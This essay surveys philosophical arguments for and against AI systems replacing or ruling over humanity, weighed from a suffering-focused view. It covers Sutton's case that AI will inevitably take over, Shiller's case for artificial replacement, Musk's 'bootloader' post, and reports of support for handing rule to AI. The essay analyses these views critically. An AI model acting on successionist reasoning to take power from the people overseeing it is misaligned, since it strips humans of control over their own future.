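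The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* page includes potentially sentient artificial beings among those whose suffering counts, and recommends cooperating with people who have other priorities. The Center's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* considers concentrating on AI because AI could lock in harmful values for a very long time or create artificial minds that suffer. It also warns that a small group may have little influence on such a crowded field, and that even successful alignment research could make AI easier to misuse. The Center suggests taking AI seriously without letting it dominate, and gives priority to neglected subjects such as artificial suffering.

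The Center for Reducing Suffering has since planned more work on AI, including a working group on s-risks and AI governance that will start in January 2027. It also hopes to add one or two researchers in AI or space governance to its staff of about three. Its *Essay contest* is about how expansion into space could affect future suffering. In *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, the Center proposes to examine policies that governments already consider for other reasons, such as national security, to see whether they would also reduce suffering.

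*The moral blind spot in AI governance* adds a danger that better engineering would not remove. An uncontrolled AI might faithfully adopt people's current values, including their indifference to much of the suffering they cause, and preserve those values indefinitely. For example, an AI that learned from how humans treat chickens could treat digital minds the same way. The paper therefore calls for responsible human control of AI and international cooperation based on compassionate values.

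So some of the people most worried about suffering want humans to stay in charge, at least for now. That would give people time to discover and correct moral mistakes, but it would help only if they used the time well. Tomasik doubts they would. He thinks if future humans discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most of them would use it to run more minds, some of whom might suffer terribly.

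## Who favours AI replacement, and is suffering their reason?

People who welcome AI successors seldom mention suffering. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel calls them AI successionists. They see AI as "the next step in cosmic evolution", believe it could become morally superior to us, and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct as a result. Samuel is alarmed and calls for a new humanism before the successionists win. Most people who worry about suffering do not welcome AI successors, because they fear what the successors might feel.

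"Morally superior" could mean that the machines would behave better than people do, which would not require them to feel anything. It could also mean that their lives would matter more than ours, but it is hard to see how a life could matter more if nobody experiences it.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that Samuel's term covers only some of the people whose plans would end *Homo sapiens*. AI successionists want newly built machines to displace us. Others want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds onto computers. Torres puts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the second group. The evidence about Amodei is that he writes hopefully about longer lives and altered biology, and suggests that digital minds might help humanity overcome its physical limits, while warning of the risks. Torres concedes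 that Amodei would probably never say in public that humans should die out, but predicts that posthumans would have no reason to keep us. That prediction could be right, but someone who expects humans and posthumans to coexist does not want extinction, even if the expectation is naive.

The investor Peter Thiel is another ambiguous case. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which Thiel was asked whether the human race should endure and hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but did not mention sparing anyone pain.

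The remark closest to suffering-focused ethics comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. Torres quotes him asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways", and interprets this as an ethical reason for getting rid of us. But Torres also reports that Yudkowsky's ideal future is full of digital beings living in huge simulations. This suggests that sadness is not his only concern, since an empty universe would eliminate it just as well.

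### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He gave his case for succession in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
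3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably take over. His argument is a forecast, so someone who dreaded that outcome could accept all four of its steps. Patel accepted them and still wanted to steer the result.

Sutton welcomes the outcome for a different reason. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust and stars, planets, life, and now designed beings. People can create intelligent beings by having children, but they do not understand how a child's intelligence works. Designers who understood intelligence could change it much faster, and the AIs they designed could design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this, and that it is up to us whether we regard the machines as our offspring.

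Patel answered that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would gladly hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have little control over the world anyway, and that he is open to change because the present state of things is "pretty bad". This could be the start of an argument from suffering, but he did not develop it. He also said that any change should be voluntary.

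Sutton is more enthusiastic elsewhere. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* describes AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development and concludes that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good". But he granted to Patel that some successions would be bad. And even if AI is inevitable, it doesn't follow that people should embrace it, just as nobody has to welcome the inevitable death of the sun.

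Sutton doesn't make consciousness a requirement in any of these remarks. A machine might understand, design and redesign things without feeling anything, so his fourth stage would have arrived even if nobody could experience it. But another of his arguments does seem to depend on machines having feelings. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Slavery is so terrible because of what it does to the enslaved. If a machine has no experiences, it is unclear whom its owner wrongs, unless one thinks that overriding a will is wrong even when nobody feels it.

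### Worthy successors and bootloaders

Dan Faggella, host of the podcast *The Trajectory*, asks his guests what a "worthy successor" to humanity would be like. David Shapiro, a former believer in succession, describes Faggella's view in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). As Shapiro understands it, Faggella values "potentia", something like the spark of life, and thinks people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

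Faggella has said that a worthy successor needs both consciousness and autopoiesis, by which he means roughly the capacity to keep developing new powers. A brilliant machine that felt nothing would therefore fail his test. Some other successors would fail too, since his conversation with Robert Wright (2026) covered successions to avoid.

The cosmologist Martin Rees, one of Faggella's guests, sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. His episode, *Martin Rees*, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", which gives no reason to step aside for machines that are not conscious.

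Elon Musk's version doesn't require the machines to be conscious. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control. Musk didn't quite say that machines should replace us, though many readers took him to mean that. But he did judge humanity's success by what it starts up, and a galaxy of unfeeling machines would count as success.

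*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for why such ideas appeal to people who build AI. They think their work is important but know it might end in disaster. This is uncomfortable, so they are drawn to stories in which they are heroes and the future will be good, and successionism is one of these. The explanation resembles Metzinger's existence bias, except that the bias here favours replacement rather than survival. It has the same weakness, because a comforting belief can still be true. It may help to explain why suffering is so rarely the reason, though. A strict negative utilitarian can tell AI developers only that the best possible future contains nothing bad, which gives them little to feel heroic about.

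### Shiller's better lives

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a *Bioethics* paper by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives the most careful argument for replacement. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and bodies that wear out.

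Shiller's main moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make the lives of later generations much better if we can do so without giving up much ourselves, even if this changes who will exist. He supports it by comparing it with a principle most people already accept, that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves. Polluters cannot excuse themselves by saying that different people would have been born if they had stopped. Shiller argues that the same reasoning applies to benefits. When our choices determine who will exist, we cannot raise or lower anybody's well-being and can only choose between a better-off group and a worse-off one, so a duty not to choose the worse-off group looks much like a duty to choose the better-off one.

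The rest of Shiller's argument is that the land, food and energy humans need might support more good lives if they went to artificial creatures. Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for them.

He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He says replacement would be the "good and decent thing" to do, without claiming that it is a strict obligation, and he allows that people may have a right to natural children.

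Somebody might object that our imperfections give life its depth. Shiller answers that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections improve a life, even mortality or a neurotic failure to find love. It is very unlikely that evolution gave us exactly the right amount of misery. Others might want to keep humans around for the sake of variety. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied, and that a token human community would be enough.

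Shiller's argument for replacement is that our successors could have better lives than we do, so replacing people with machines that felt nothing would defeat the purpose. He calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created conscious minds. He even says readers can treat the paper as a *reductio*, an argument that at least one of its assumptions must be wrong because together they lead to an absurd conclusion.

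Shiller discusses suffering mainly in a footnote, where he considers a stronger thesis, that artificial beings should replace all animals as well as humans. He finds it about as plausible as the thesis that they should replace humans alone. Replacing all animals would end an immense amount of suffering in nature. But Shiller wants the replacements to have lives of optimal well-being, whereas a strict negative utilitarian would be satisfied once the suffering stopped.

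In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that the lives of people alive now would be more meaningful if human-like lives continued after them, and that robots could provide those lives. This is a reason to create machines, but not to replace humans with them. Whether unfeeling machines would serve this purpose presumably depends on what people find meaningful. People might be comforted to know that robots will carry on after them, but much less so if those robots aren't conscious.

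### A backup for humanity

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, reject antinatalism and regard human extinction as a great loss. They want artificial successors only as a fallback if something like climate change or an incurable virus is about to wipe out humanity. Their model is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who studies a sick girl in order to take her place if the girl dies. Successors could similarly learn the voices, memories, habits and tastes of particular people. An algorithm would choose which people to copy and which human traits to keep, because Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voters could ever agree.

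They think these robots would probably not be conscious, and admit that much of what is valuable would then be lost. But they believe some of it would remain. The robots could keep expanding human knowledge, and could behave morally, as Klara does when she gives up a part of herself to help her friend. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until there were creatures like us again.

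Lavazza and Vilaça suggest favouring people with the richest inner lives for copying, perhaps writers, or those who have suffered more adversity. If the copies feel nothing, they would reproduce the writers' sentences but not the experience for which the writers were chosen.

Restarting life is also the feature that a strict negative utilitarian would hate most. These robots would work to bring sentience back, whereas Morioka's antinatalists stay on a dead planet to make sure it never returns. Lavazza and Vilaça borrow part of their case from the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if Earth has the only sentient life in the universe, that life has cosmic importance. Kahane notes that pessimists can agree that it would be this important, since they think its value is negative. They would see a machine that restarted life as a cosmic disaster.

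In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the proposal, Erler (2024) doubts that unconscious successors would preserve much of value. He asks whether you would choose to live longer if you had to spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything you did. You might acquire vast knowledge, master the piano and finish your novel, but nobody would ever consciously read it. Erler thinks few people would want this. He asks the same about a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each improving endlessly at its own subject with no conscious observer.

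A person who wants her work finished for its own sake might accept the sleepwalking years. Most people would probably see little value in them, which supports ranking a non-conscious civilization equal to an empty universe. But Erler compares sleepwalking only with having no extra years. If the alternative were extra years of agony, many people would choose to sleepwalk, and defenders of suffering-focused views justify their ranking in this way. Erler's example doesn't show that ordinary human life is more like the agony.

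Erler thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. Conscious successors might even be the same people as us. On the view that a person survives through a chain of memories, beliefs and desires, humans could turn into posthumans, and the species would disappear without anybody dying. He calls this a benign extinction. It would appeal to a strict negative utilitarian only if the posthumans would suffer less than we do.

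### When the successor feels nothing

The case for replacement can hold even if the successors feel nothing, and the suffering-focused version does not strictly require that they feel nothing.

| Argument | What it values | Verdict on a successor that feels nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Better lives | A terrible loss |
| Faggella | Consciousness and growing powers | Not a worthy successor |
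| Sutton on the stages of the universe | Designed intelligence | Still a great step forward |
| Musk's bootloader | Spreading superintelligence | A success |
| Lavazza and Vilaça | Continuing what is valuable about humans | Better than nothing, worse than a conscious successor |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Less suffering | Tied for best, if it never causes suffering |

If the machines that replace humans are not conscious, the remaining arguments for replacement are those that value intelligence or achievement for its own sake. These arguments are also the hardest to believe in this case, because most people would be disappointed if the universe's great achievement were trillions of machines solving problems that mattered to no one.

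The suffering-focused argument can also favour successors who do feel, provided that they suffer less than humans and animals would. Suppose that human survival contains 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, and that *p* is the chance that the successors are conscious. If they are conscious, they will have ten times as much of both. If not, they will have neither. Traditional utilitarians favour replacement if

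*p* × (1,000 − 600) > 100 − 60

so *p* must be above 10%. Strict negative utilitarians favour it if *p* × 600 < 60, so *p* must be below 10%. They disagree at every other value of *p*.

Shiller hopes for successors that are better than a larger version of us. Suppose that good design cuts their suffering from 600 units to 100. Traditional utilitarians then favour replacement when *p* is above about 4%, and strict negative utilitarians favour it when *p* is below 60%, so both groups favour it between those values. If the successors' suffering would be below 60 units, strict negative utilitarians favour replacement however likely the successors are to be conscious.

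So the two sides could form an alliance, but Shiller's argument about resources makes it fragile. If each artificial creature suffered a tenth as much as a human, but the same resources supported a hundred times as many of them, total suffering would be ten times greater. Shiller could accept that for the sake of the happiness that came with it.

### What the public thinks

The best-known survey on extinction, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), predates the current argument about AI. Its 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and British students. In the main experiment, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity, and one that killed everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

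Only about 23% chose the second difference, as Parfit would have. The share rose to about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to about 77% when participants learned that survivors would build a utopia. The researchers concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. When those are removed, or the future is expected to be very good, many more people care about what extinction would prevent.

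This is awkward for antinatalists, since many participants saw the loss of a very good future as a reason to regret extinction. We can learn less from it about AI, because no machines took over in these scenarios. A participant who regretted the lost utopia might have been content with happy robots or wanted the utopia to be human. To find out, researchers would need to vary whether the successors feel anything and whether the humans are killed or have no children.

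Most current claims about opinion on AI concern a milder idea than replacement, that of letting an AI rule over living humans. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) calls this idea extremely unpopular with the general public. He also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Her estimate is an impression of a community she knows, not a poll result, and Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports such a handover.

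In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule us all. He told her he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die". He accepts a machine ruler because he wants people to go on living. A successionist might see his fear as attachment to a species whose work is done, and a strict negative utilitarian would say that deaths do not in themselves make a future bad.
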